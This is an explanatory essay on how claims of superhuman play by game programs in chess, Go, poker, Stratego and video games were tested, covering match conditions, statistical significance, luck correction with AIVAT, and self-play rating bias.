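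Professionals also acknowledged AlphaGo's superiority. Gu Li, one of the players who lost online, wrote that it had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players". Morris reports that another professional, Ali Jabarin, ran into Ke Jie after one of Ke's losses and found him shocked and repeating that the program was too strong. These are expert opinions, but they are more credible because they come from players who had lost and had reason to make excuses.

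A human has since beaten a top Go program on even terms, though people sometimes say otherwise. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any professional. He played without computer help, using a method that another program had discovered by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. His wins show that a program can be superhuman against opponents who play normally and still lose badly to someone who knows its weaknesses. They don't suggest that people have caught up at ordinary Go.

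### The dispute over Deep Blue

The chess world was much slower to accept Deep Blue's victory. Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, called the match a milestone, then asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human and answered "No, at least not yet." Schaeffer had built the checkers program Chinook, so he had no obvious reason to belittle a machine's success.

Keene (1997), in the chess column *Blue funk*, objected that six games were a decidedly small sample and that the margin was minimal. The combined score of the 1996 and 1997 matches supports him, since Kasparov led 6½ to 5½. However, the 1997 machine was stronger than the 1996 one.

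IBM had also prepared specifically for Kasparov. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on Deep Blue's chess knowledge since August 1996, and other grandmasters tested it. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, the team also developed ways to disguise the computer's strategy. A human challenger for the title would first have had to beat other leading players in the Candidates matches, but IBM got its match by offering Kasparov a large sum. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that the style of Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion, might give Deep Blue trouble. They pointed out that beating the top-rated player doesn't guarantee beating everyone below him. Deep Blue had no other serious opponents on its record, so nobody could check whether it would beat them too.

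Kasparov's main complaint was that IBM could study decades of his games, while he had seen almost nothing of the new machine. In 1996 he had lost the first game, worked out the program's weaknesses during the match and won three of the remaining five games, so he knew how much such knowledge could help. Pelrine's wins against KataGo suggest that his concern was justified.

The same objection applies to Lee Sedol, who could study only the games that a much weaker version of AlphaGo had played against Fan Hui. It applies much less to Ke Jie, who had 60 recent games to study before the match in Wuzhen, including his own defeats, and still lost the match.

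Kasparov, in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, also objected that IBM was "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor of the event". The rules only partly support this, because an outside society appointed the arbiter. But IBM did pay the officials, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought the concern was fair, though they noted that it hadn't bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote that he had accepted the conditions and that the loss was his own fault. Because he accepted them, the result is valid, but only for a match played under those conditions.

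A rematch could have answered most of this. Kasparov proposed ten games over twenty days under an independent organiser, and asked to see the logs of ten Deep Blue games beforehand. When reporters asked that May about another match, the IBM scientist Joe Hoane replied that there were "a lot of great chess players", according to Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*. By October IBM had turned Kasparov down and retired Deep Blue from chess. A spokesperson compared the victory to climbing Everest. Keene predicted that many chess players would see the refusal as cynical, and suggested that people might think IBM was afraid of losing.

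IBM eventually published Deep Blue's logs for all six games. Outsiders could use them to examine how the machine had chosen its moves, but the logs provided no further match results.

### How later chess matches answered the objections

Other programs took up the challenge, under rules that reflected Kasparov's complaints. In January 2003 he played Deep Junior, an Israeli program, in New York. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) prints the agreed terms. The time limits were the same as in 1997, but much else was different:

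- The international chess federation, FIDE, appointed the arbiter, subject to both sides' agreement.
- Kasparov received a working copy of the program, no more than about six months out of date, to practise against.
- After each game the operator gave the arbiter the machine's log and a copy of the program, so that officials could recreate any disputed position.
- The machine could not connect to the internet or to another computer during play, and no chess expert could influence its moves.

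Only the officials could see the logs, so Kasparov couldn't study them between games. The programmers could still change the program from one game to the next. The rules therefore dealt with the suspicion of cheating more thoroughly than with the problem of an opponent that could change during the match.

The match ended 3–3. A few months earlier, Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, had drawn 4–4 with another program, Deep Fritz. In November 2003 Kasparov drew 2–2 with a different version of Fritz. Including the two Deep Blue matches, Kasparov and Kramnik played 30 match games against leading programs from 1996 to 2003 and scored 15½ points to the programs' 14½. The best players and the best programs were still about level six years after Deep Blue's victory, so the sceptics of 1997 were right to wait.

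The margin widened in London in 2005, when the British grandmaster Michael Adams lost 5½ to ½ to Hydra, a program running on special-purpose hardware. Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, a history of chess programs after 1997, suggests that this was the first major match in which a program routed a top grandmaster. If two equal players draw half their games, a given player scores at least 5½ in about one of every 315 six-game matches. Adams was not the world champion, so the result alone couldn't show that Hydra was better than every human player.

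In 2006 Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz. The program won two games, one of them after Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move, and drew the other four. A program equal in strength to Kramnik would do at least that well 19 percent of the time, the same figure as for AlphaGo's match with Lee. Taken alone, the result was hardly stronger evidence than Deep Blue's.

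But together, the two matches answered much of the criticism of the 1997 match. Different programs had beaten different grandmasters, so preparation against one man could no longer explain the results. Fritz was also a commercial product, so any grandmaster could buy a version and play it as often as he liked to look for weaknesses. Nobody outside IBM had been able to do that with Deep Blue.

Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in November 2005 is the last known win by a grandmaster against a leading program at normal tournament pace and without a handicap. Hardly anyone has arranged such games since 2006, so the lack of later wins is weaker evidence than it sounds. But people stopped arranging them because they expected the program to win, and programs have improved enormously since. When Newborn finished his book in 2010, he had little doubt that the best programs were stronger than the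 best people.

### Where expert judgment came back in

Although the rules decide who wins, most games between strong players end before checkmate or a final count. Four of the five formal games between AlphaGo and Fan Hui ended when he resigned. A player who resigns is making an expert judgment that the position is lost. Others can usually trust that judgment because the player loses the game by resigning. AlphaGo also resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10 percent.

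Kasparov's second game against Deep Blue shows how a player's opinion of his opponent's strength can distort a match result. He resigned in a bad position, and analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw. Kasparov explained that he had trusted the machine's calculations and assumed that it wouldn't have allowed such an escape. If he had drawn that game and the others had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3 instead of in a loss for him.

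The same game led Kasparov to suspect cheating, because he was judging the machine by what would be hard or easy for a person. He thought one quiet bishop move was beyond any computer, and couldn't see how a machine that found it could then miss a draw. Schaeffer and Plaat had a simpler explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three, because its first choice, a queen move, looked worse the further it searched. It missed the draw because the drawing line was slightly too long for its search to reach.

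Experts also disagreed about what the six games showed. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his opportunities. Chabris, a former editor of *American Chess Journal*, concluded that Deep Blue was among the greatest chess players of all time. A longer match could have made this disagreement unimportant, but a one-point margin was too small to settle it.

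As programs overtook the human champions, commentators became less willing to criticise their moves. In 1997, commentators in New York made fun of Deep Blue's "computer moves". In 2010, Newborn called his own analysis of the leading programs' games a risky business, because people who criticise a player stronger than the world's best humans are often mistaken.

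## Games with luck, hidden information or fast reflexes

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and nothing is random, so luck comes only from the players. Other games involve more chance. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, an IBM program for the dice game backgammon, lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Canaan and colleagues call this result very close to parity, and a few different rolls could have reversed it.

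Hidden information causes a further problem, because players who have something to hide must be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to pick at random, with each option equally likely. That strategy breaks even on average against every opponent, so even a perfect player's record would look ordinary.

Game theorists call this strategy a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by being the only one to change strategy. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that an equilibrium player cannot lose on average in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, provided the players take turns in each seat. Poker opponents, unlike rock-paper-scissors opponents, make mistakes that lose them chips even against an equilibrium player. A program that plays close to equilibrium therefore wins in the long run, though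 this may take a very large number of hands.

### How many hands a poker match needs

Researchers give poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets that start each hand. Poker players consider 100 mbb, a tenth of a big blind per hand, an immense win rate, according to Kim and Sandholm's *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

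The usual test game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two private cards, share up to five face-up cards, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million hands between two copies of a program and found that the result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. The standard error of a win rate over n hands is therefore about 13,000/√n mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand.

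| Hands | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 411 mbb |
| 10,000 | 130 mbb |
| 100,000 | 41 mbb |
| 1,000,000 | 13 mbb |

Even a very large lead of 100 mbb per hand takes about 68,000 hands to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals by more than 90 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. By the same formula, that is about two standard errors, and Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of significance, even though each professional had played for dozens of hours.

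### Libratus and mirrored deals

Carnegie Mellon tried again in January 2017 with Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm. Four specialists in heads-up poker played it for 20 days. *Top poker pros face off vs. artificial intelligence* (Spice and Allen, 2017) gave the match's length as 120,000 hands on the opening day, so neither side could choose to stop while ahead.

The organisers also used mirrored deals. They paired the professionals, and each player in a pair got the cards that Libratus held against the other. Suppose a deal gives one side a pair of aces and the other a pair of kings. At the first table the professional has the aces and wins 30 big blinds. At the second table Libratus has the aces and wins 36. Libratus is 6 big blinds ahead over the two hands, and the advantage of holding the aces cancels out.

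Mirroring removes only part of the luck. Players still make random choices, and a hand may end at one table before the shared cards that decided it at the other are dealt. The partners also must not talk to each other during play. Programs can play the same deal twice, because they don't have to remember the first time. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested programs this way at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two. Each program played the same 10,000 deals in both roles.

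Libratus finished \$1,766,250 in chips ahead of four poker professionals, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. With a big blind of \$100, it won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Brown (2018) reports that Libratus also beat each professional individually, and gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the overall result, which is the probability of a margin at least this large if only luck were involved.

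The p-value assumes that the hands were independent, which they weren't. The professionals studied together between sessions to find weaknesses, and each night Libratus repaired the three most important ones they had been exploiting. Brown offers the p-value only as a guide to how much luck was involved, and considers the margin an unambiguous victory in any case. That seems fair, but the match tested a system that kept improving on a supercomputer between sessions rather than a finished program.

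The chips were not real money. Jason Les, one of the four, said that players usually pay a lot to learn from a superior opponent, but "at least I'm not losing any money". To give the professionals a reason to play well, the organisers guaranteed each of them \$20,000 and divided another \$120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

### Correcting for luck

Evaluators can also estimate how lucky a player was and subtract that luck from the player's score. Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, does this in three ways, each illustrated here with made-up numbers.

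The method first corrects for the cards. Before play, the evaluator fixes estimates of how much each position is worth to the program. For example, half the possible shared cards might make the program's position worth +4 chips and the other half −4, for an average of 0. If a good card comes and the program wins 6 chips, the evaluator subtracts 4 and records +2. If a bad card comes and the program loses 3, the evaluator adds 4 and records +1. The two hands average +1.5 with or without the correction, but the correction reduces the gap between them from 9 chips to 1.

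AIVAT then treats the program's own random choices the same way. Suppose that after a bad card the program bluffs one time in three, and the evaluator values its position at −2 after a bluff and −5 otherwise. The average is −4. AIVAT subtracts 2 chips when the program bluffs and adds 1 when it doesn't, and these adjustments also average to zero.

Finally, AIVAT averages over the private cards the program could have held. The opponent can't see those cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever the cards were. Suppose the program bets 6 chips and the opponent calls. Under the program's strategy, such a bet comes from a winning hand three times in four and a losing bluff otherwise. The evaluator records ¾ × 6 − ¼ × 6 = +3, whichever hand the program actually had. AIVAT also makes the first two corrections across all these possible hands.

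For a single random event, the correction is

$$\text{corrected result} = \text{chips won} - \big(u_{\text{after}} - \bar{u}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

where $u_{\text{after}}$ is the estimated value of the position after the event and $\bar{u}_{\text{before}}$ is the average over everything that could have happened. The term in brackets averages zero for any set of estimates, provided the evaluator knows the true probabilities. Bad estimates therefore leave more luck in the result, but don't favour either side. Had the evaluator valued the shared cards at +1 and −1, the two hands would have come out at +5 and −2, which still average +1.5.

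Burch and colleagues tested the method on simulated matches, including some at Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game invented for research.

| Match | Standard deviation per hand, counting chips | With AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, program against itself | 3.51 chips | 0.006 |
| Leduc, program against a random caller and raiser | 5.76 | 1.44 |
| No-limit hold'em, program against itself | 25.96 | 8.10 |
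| No-limit hold'em, program against a stronger one | 26.31 | 8.30 |

The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. In no-limit hold'em, the method cuts the standard deviation to less than a third, so one corrected hand is worth about ten uncorrected ones. It is still used to test language models. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), 5,000 corrected hands in its tests give as precise a result as about 150,000 uncorrected ones.

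### Pluribus, which lost chips and won the experiment

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm applied AIVAT to Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, so the case for Pluribus rested entirely on its results. The test drew on 13 professionals who had each won more than \$1 million at poker. Five of them played against one copy of the program each day, for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. They played under fixed aliases, so they could learn one another's habits, and earned between \$0.40 and \$1.60 per hand depending on performance.

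Pluribus lost 70 mbb per hand in actual chips, with a standard error of 88. After the AIVAT correction, it won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. The two results are compatible, because a player with a true win rate of 48 could easily have an uncorrected result of −70 over so few hands. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which tests only whether Pluribus was profitable. A two-tailed test would give about 0.055, so this experiment alone is modest evidence.

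In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information identifying their opponents, so they couldn't team up against the human. They won by 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. If Pluribus only broke even in both formats, combined results this good would occur about once in 500 attempts.

Each man received \$2,000, and the one who did better received another \$2,000. A player who knew he was behind might take extra risks to win the bonus, so the researchers didn't tell either man how the other was doing.

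Pluribus lost chips overall in the main experiment. The claim that it won depends on AIVAT's estimates of what positions were worth. These estimates resemble expert judgment, but errors in them only add noise, while an expert's errors can favour the wrong player.

That protection disappears if the evaluator chooses the estimates after seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm showed this by fitting estimates to the Pluribus data itself. With one set, all 14 players appeared to be winning more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other sets, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that any player they chose was winning, or that the same player was losing. They conclude that evaluators must fix their estimates before the data come in, though they don't dispute the original Pluribus result.

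Outsiders also can't reproduce the full correction because the probabilities behind Pluribus's choices are not public, so Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the cards. An older method of correcting for the cards gave −98 mbb with a standard error of 85. Kim and Sandholm's own method, which gives less weight to hands whose estimates are uncertain, gave −22 mbb with a standard error of 75. The weighting reduced the number of hands needed by 43 percent compared with using the same estimates unweighted, but by only about 27 percent compared with counting chips.

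### Two Stratego programs with similar scores

Two programs have scored about 85 percent against people at the board game Stratego, but only one of them has a good claim to be superhuman. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a 10-by-10 board. Moving a piece onto an enemy piece reveals both to the players and removes at least one. Capturing the enemy flag wins the game. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 private hands in Texas hold'em.

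The first program, DeepMind's DeepNash, won 42 of 50 ranked games (84 percent) on the games website Gravon in April 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) reports that it reached third place in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. The paper describes DeepNash as playing at human expert level and does not call it superhuman.

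Sokota and colleagues think even the Gravon result needs qualifying. Most serious players had left the site by then, and its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use again. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Sokota and colleagues have a stake in this view because they built a competing program, but the 19–9 record is good support for it.

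Their program, Ataraxos, faced a much harder test against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He agreed to play 20 games over three weeks, which limited fatigue and gave him time to prepare between games. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. He received \$1,000 for taking part, plus \$100 for each win and \$50 for each draw.

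Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting a draw as half a win, its effective win rate was 85 percent. For the significance test, the researchers asked how likely such a record would be if neither player were more likely to win. Leaving out the draws, there were 16 decisive games, which can turn out in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely ways. In one of these Ataraxos wins all 16, and in 16 it wins 15 and loses 1. The probability of at least 15 wins is therefore

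$$p = \frac{16 + 1}{2^{16}} = \frac{17}{65{,}536} \approx 0.00026$$

Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were far from independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach in response to earlier games. The formula treats 16 games as 16 separate pieces of evidence, but they amount to fewer if a player keeps trying a plan that doesn't work. However, adaptation should have helped Niemeijer, and the former world champion Vincent de Boer called the arrangement a large handicap for the program. The p-value is therefore approximate, but the games would have to be very strongly dependent on each other for luck to be a plausible explanation.

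The size of the lead is less certain. An 85 percent score corresponds to about 300 Elo points, but a rough 95 percent interval for the score runs from 73 to 97 percent, or 170 to 620 points. Sokota and colleagues also consider Elo a flawed measure for Stratego, partly because random play keeps margins small. Max Roelofs, a three-time world championship runner-up, said that margins between top players are razor-thin, which makes 15–1 more impressive than it would be in a game with less chance.

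Niemeijer's style might have suited Ataraxos, but Ataraxos also faced a range of styles at the 2025 world championship, where attendees won only two of 40 demonstration games against it. Not all of these players were as strong as Niemeijer.

The researchers also built a program for Barrage, a faster and riskier version with eight pieces a side. Three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion, played it in 50-game series.

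| Opponent | Program | Wins–losses–draws | Effective win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked 4th | Without search | 29–17–4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd | Without search | 36–12–2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | Without search | 26–21–3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | With search | 31–14–5 | 67% |

The version without search chose its moves without looking ahead, because part of the full system was still in training. It beat Niemeijer 26–21, but an equal player would do at least that well about 28 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show that this version was better than him. The full version beat him 31–14, even though he already knew how the program tended to arrange its pieces. An equal player would do at least that well about 1 percent of the time. Sokota and colleagues give a p-value below 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for all four series together, with the same warning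 about independence. That figure combines two versions of the program, so the last series is the best evidence for the finished version.

A match between Ataraxos and DeepNash would have been a useful check. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for one, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Reflexes and perception in video games

Speed is part of the skill in many video games, unlike in Stratego and poker, so a program can beat a champion by reacting faster or having a better view of the game, even if its strategy is no better.

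DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds an army and directs many units at the same time. It beat the professionals TLO and MaNa in private matches. In those matches it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from both players, whereas a person has to move a camera around. DeepMind then made the program control a camera too, and MaNa won the live game that followed, though one game is too few to show whether the camera made the difference. Critics also objected that AlphaStar directed its units far more efficiently than a person could. Later in 2019, a version with a camera and a limit on its rate of actions ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the public server, which doesn't establish that it could beat the world champion.

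OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. According to Canaan and colleagues, it beat a team of strong semi-professionals in 2018 and lost to professionals later that year. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions. Players could choose from only a limited set of characters, so the match did not cover the full game.

The program also received the health and attack strength of every visible unit directly, while a person has to click on the units one at a time to see theirs. OpenAI gave it a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly that of a human. The researcher Mike Cook still thought some of its interruptions and coordinated attacks looked impossible for people. Even with equal reaction times, a program has an advantage if it needs no further time to read the screen or aim a mouse.

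After the OG match, OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days. It won 99.4 percent of its competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had a 0.6 percent chance of winning each game, a streak of ten would occur about once in 10²² attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a weakness. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had learned to beat both the Dota and StarCraft programs with practice. They suggested that the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, unlike those for two-player poker.

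### Whether the contest has to be fair

Canaan and colleagues' seven dimensions of fairness are useful for sorting out these complaints.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Perception | AlphaStar at first observed the whole map without moving a camera |
| Action | OpenAI Five could select a target without aiming a mouse |
| Experience | Ataraxos trained on 163 million games |
| Recorded knowledge | Deep Blue had a library of openings and endgames |
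| Computing power | Libratus used about 600 nodes of a supercomputer |
| Psychology | Ke Jie called psychological factors possibly the weakest part of human beings |
| Common sense | A person new to a video game expects coins to be good and fire to be bad |

Most of these inequalities favour the machine, though people usually have more common sense. Canaan and colleagues point out that contests between people mainly regulate perception and action, for example through weight classes and bans on some equipment. People treat differences in experience, knowledge, calculation and nerve as part of a player's skill. Many people call a machine's victory unfair because it had more training, but nobody makes that complaint about a chess champion who had studied more than an opponent.

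Removing every difference between the program and human players would defeat the purpose of the test. A program made to tire and panic like a person would play worse, and making it press the keys with a robot arm would mostly test the arm. A claim of superhuman play covers only the stated conditions, so even an unequal contest can support it. OpenAI Five had direct access to the game's data when it beat the world champions at a restricted form of Dota 2. The result doesn't show that it had the better strategy, because it may have won through its perception and coordination.

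To support a claim about strategy, the developers would have to remove those advantages and see whether the program still won. They could slow its reactions, restrict its view and add errors to its aim, then play enough games at each setting to measure the effect. Few such advantages existed in Stratego, because players had a 15-minute reserve plus three free seconds for every move.

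## Ratings from games between programs

A match that one side wins almost every time gives little information about how much stronger the winner is. Once Go and chess programs had become much stronger than people, developers therefore compared new programs with other programs, which were close enough in strength to win some of the games. Programs can also play thousands of games at little expense and without tiring. But no person takes part in these games, so a claim that the winner is superhuman depends on a chain of results leading back to games against a human player.

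### AlphaGo Zero's gate

DeepMind used games between programs in AlphaGo Zero's training. The program learned by playing against itself, and the researchers wanted the best available network to play those games. After every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of the network and had it play 400 games against the current best. If the copy won more than 55 percent, it replaced the current best. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50 percent so that a copy would not be chosen because of noise alone.

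A 55 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and passing takes at least 221 wins. An equal player averages 200 wins out of 400 with a standard deviation of √(400 × ¼) = 10, so 221 is about two standard deviations above the average. The chance of passing rises steeply with the new network's true lead:

| True lead of the new network | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20 points behind | 0.07% |
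| 0 | 2% |
| 20 points | 18% |
| 35 points | 48% |
| 70 points | 98% |

These figures assume 400 independent games. Both networks always played the move their search had examined most, so some games may have been alike. If so, chance affected the result more than the figures indicate.

The gate rejects many small but real improvements. This does little harm, because training continues after a rejection and a later copy can pass. Promoting an equally strong network by luck also does little harm, because it plays the next games just as well. But such promotions would mislead anyone who used the gate to measure progress. The three-day training run had 700,000 steps and so about 700 candidates. If every candidate had been exactly as strong as the current network, about 14 would still have passed, each appearing at least 37 points stronger. Adding up those margins would give about 500 points of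 false progress.

A gate of this kind could even promote players in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if the current best player always chooses rock, a player who always chooses paper passes with a perfect score. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors, so after three promotions the original player is back. Games against a fixed outside opponent would reveal this, because the score against that opponent would stop rising.

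DeepMind took precautions against such circles. While training the 2016 AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues had the network play randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it wouldn't learn to beat only the latest one. For AlphaGo Zero, they also tested successive versions against older programs with fixed ratings. They report smooth progress, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested.

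AlphaGo Zero's own evaluations also affected the results of its training games. To save computing time, the program resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. The researchers switched resignation off in a tenth of the self-play games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won. They set the threshold to keep the share of these mistaken resignations below 5 percent.

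### The chain back to Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In 2016 Silver and colleagues tied their rating scale to human ratings through one player, Fan Hui, whose published rating of 2,908 they held fixed. They ran a tournament between programs at five seconds a move, then added Fan's ten games against AlphaGo, ignoring the difference in time per move. The multi-machine version of AlphaGo was rated 3,140, the commercial program Crazy Stone 1,929 and the old open-source program GnuGo 431.

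The rating of every program on that list relative to people depends on those ten games. AlphaGo's 8–2 score is consistent with a rating anywhere from about 40 points below Fan's to 635 points above it. An error in that difference would raise or lower all the programs' ratings without changing the gaps between them.

Ranks on the Go server KGS, where several of the programs had played people, provide a rough check on those gaps. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan and Pachi, an open-source program, 2 dan. Silver and colleagues equate one rank with roughly 230 points, so four ranks should come to about 920, but the two programs were only 631 points apart in their tournament. This suggests that a gap of several hundred points can easily be off by a few hundred, though it doesn't show that the tournament was wrong, because the ranks are coarse and the programs on the server may have been different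 versions.

For the 2017 ratings, the researchers kept the earlier values for the older programs and included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

| Program | Rating | Human results behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | None |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | Match with Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | Match with Lee Sedol |
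| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | None listed |
| AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days | 5,185 | None |

The network in the first row picks its move without looking ahead. Its rating is 147 points above that of Fan Hui, a European champion, which predicts that it would score about 70 percent against him. The researchers report no such match, and a professional might do better than predicted. AlphaGo Zero learned late in training to handle "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, and a player that never looks ahead might well misjudge one.

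The paper doesn't report a match between the full AlphaGo Zero and a person either. Its superhuman status is inferred by transitivity, since Zero beat programs that had beaten the best people. The strongest argument of this kind rests on two match results and doesn't need the rating scale. Master won 60 straight online games against professionals, and Zero beat Master 89–11. In rating points, these results support a lead of at least 500 for Master over the professionals it met and a further lead of at least 250 for Zero over Master. If the two leads add up, Zero would lose to those professionals about once in 76 games. Zero would still be the better player even if that sum were badly wrong. To be weaker than those professionals, it would have to lose to people whom Master beats almost every time, while beating Master in nine games out of ten.

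Silver and Hassabis called AlphaGo Zero "arguably the strongest Go player in history". The evidence from 2017 supports this claim for games against opponents who play in the usual way.

### Checking the published gaps

AlphaGo Zero's best-known results come from two versions that people often confuse. The version that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 had trained for three days. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11 and has the rating of 5,185. DeepMind played both matches under the time controls used in the Seoul match, whereas the ratings come from games played at five seconds a move.

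| Pairing | Rating gap | Losses the gap predicts | 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-day Zero over Master | 327 | 1 in 7.6 | 89–11 |
| Master over AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 1 in 630 | None reported |
| 40-day Zero over AlphaGo Lee | 1,446 | 1 in 4,100 | None reported |

The gap between Zero and Master fits their match well. Taken alone, 89–11 implies a lead of

$$400 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{89}{11}\right) \approx 363 \text{ points,}$$

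with a 95 percent interval from about 250 to 490. The published 327 is well inside it, so the much slower pace made no visible difference to the gap between these two programs.

No comparable evidence supports the 1,446-point gap between Zero and AlphaGo Lee. The 100–0 score came from the smaller Zero, and even for that version it establishes a lead of only about 600 points. DeepMind would have had to play about 41,000 games to see the larger Zero lose ten at the predicted rate.

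The figure of 1,446 is therefore best read as a summary of how the programs in DeepMind's tournament did against one another. It is conclusive evidence that Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, but it doesn't establish whether the lead was 1,000 points or 1,500.

### Self-play bias

Silver and colleagues write that they added the matches against people because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They don't describe how the bias arises, but a likely cause is that related programs have the same weaknesses. A new version that repairs one weakness, or searches slightly deeper in the same kind of position, can win game after game against its predecessor. Its results would improve much less against an unrelated opponent, which may never have exploited that weakness.

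DeepMind's 2016 results allow a test of this idea. The full AlphaGo evaluated positions in two ways, with a neural network and with "rollouts", which are fast games played out to the end. The researchers also tested one version without that network and another without rollouts. All three versions played each other as well as Crazy Stone and Zen, which started with four extra stones to keep the games close. The difference in strength between two versions can therefore be calculated from their direct games or from their scores against the same outside program.

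| Stronger and weaker version | Gap from direct games | Gap through Crazy Stone | Gap through Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo over the version without the judging network | 511 | 189 | 192 |
| Full AlphaGo over the version without rollouts | 798 | 556 | 506 |
| Version without the judging network over the version without rollouts | 78 | 367 | 314 |

In the first row, the direct games suggest that the judging network adds more than 500 points, but it added fewer than 200 against either outside opponent. The difference is far too large to be luck. The second row shows a similar difference, though a 99 percent score gives an imprecise estimate of a rating gap.

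In the third row, the two reduced versions were nearly level with each other, but one did far better against outside programs. So games between related programs don't always exaggerate a gap. The extra stones may have affected some of these figures, but they can't easily explain why one gap shrinks against outside programs and another grows.

The bias is mainly a problem for estimates of how much a program has improved. Adding human results helps to correct it, but Fan Hui and Lee Sedol played a total of only 15 games against AlphaGo. Those games can rule out a greatly inflated scale, but they are too few to determine whether AlphaGo Zero's rating should be 5,185 or 4,800.

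### Chess engine lists

Chess has a much larger network of games between programs, usually called engines. CCRL, a volunteer group, has run engine matches for about two decades. Its blitz rating list from May (CCRL, 2026) covers 2,782 programs and 1,961,809 games. The group computes the ratings with BayesElo, as DeepMind did.

CCRL's testers normally play about 30 games between any two engines and avoid pairing engines whose ratings differ by around 400 points or more, so the top engines mostly play each other. Stockfish 17.1 led the May list at 3,792. Its opponents were rated only 76 points lower on average, although it led engines further down the list by more than a thousand points.

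CCRL keeps several rating lists, and the same engine can have very different ratings on them. The more recent figures below are from *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026). Fischer random chess shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game, and Chess324 is another variant that changes the starting position.

| CCRL list | Stockfish | Reckless 0.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
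| Blitz, May 2026 | 3,792 (version 17.1) | 3,766 |
| Chess324, September 2026 | 3,829 (version 18) | 3,822 |
| Fischer random, September 2026 | 4,093 (version 18) | 4,101 |

Reckless is an open-source rival to Stockfish. The same version is rated 335 points higher in the last row than in the first because each list has its own pool of opponents and its own starting level. Ratings can therefore be compared only within a row. The differences within each row are tiny, and on the Fischer random list the margins of error are large enough that either engine could be the stronger one.

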